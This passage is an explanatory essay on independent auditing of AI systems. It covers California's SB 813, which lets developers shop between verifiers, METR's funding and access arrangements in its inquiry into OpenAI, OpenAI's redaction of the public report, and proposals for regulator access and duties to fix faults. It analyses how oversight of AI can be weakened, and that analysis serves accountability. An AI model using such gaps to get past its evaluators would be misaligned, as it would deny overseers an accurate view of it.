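SB 813 lets a developer pay its verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good verdict, but a verifier that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The developer can also try one verifier after another until one passes the system, which is as misleading as repeating a test until the system passes. The law requires verifiers to report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but not on how many systems failed. A regulator could close this gap by choosing the verifier itself or by requiring developers to register every assessment before it starts.

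METR charged OpenAI no fee for its inquiry, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Without that access, the researchers couldn't have examined the data in time, and few nonprofits could pay that much for six days of analysis. Stan (2026) points out this dependence in *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

Besides money, the need for continued access can put pressure on outside evaluators. METR writes that it knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. It says this affected some of its judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but that it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't face this pressure, because their access wouldn't depend on an invitation.

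Qualified people are also scarce. One writer of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, is on the list of possible scientific advisers to the companies' standards body, although the body's planners hadn't contacted everyone on the list. If Barnes took the post, the head of an evaluation group would be advising the body that accredits evaluators.

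Government evaluators would depend less on the companies, if the government can recruit and pay them. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, and the AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies test one another's models. Rivals have the skills and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them and might learn one another's secrets.

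Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. A full report on a filter's weaknesses would help attackers, and details of training would help competitors. OpenAI could therefore remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It also limited the public report to 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. Critics still objected that the company under investigation shouldn't control what investigators publish, and called for the kind of access that air-crash investigators have.

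A regulator could receive the full evidence while the public gets a shorter version. SB 813 partly takes this approach. It lets a verifier remove trade secrets and security details from its annual report if the verifier describes what it removed and why, and keeps the original for five years. Cryptographic proofs could eventually also help by showing that a model with secret weights achieved a stated score on an agreed test, though the public would still have to trust whoever chose the test.

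Access also achieves little if nobody has to act on the findings. Interviewed for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. Bogen wants common measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to the people they affect, and a duty to fix the faults. SB 813 imposes no such duty. Its main legal effect is in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where a court may consider an audit that followed the standards identified under the law, though the audit doesn't settle the case.
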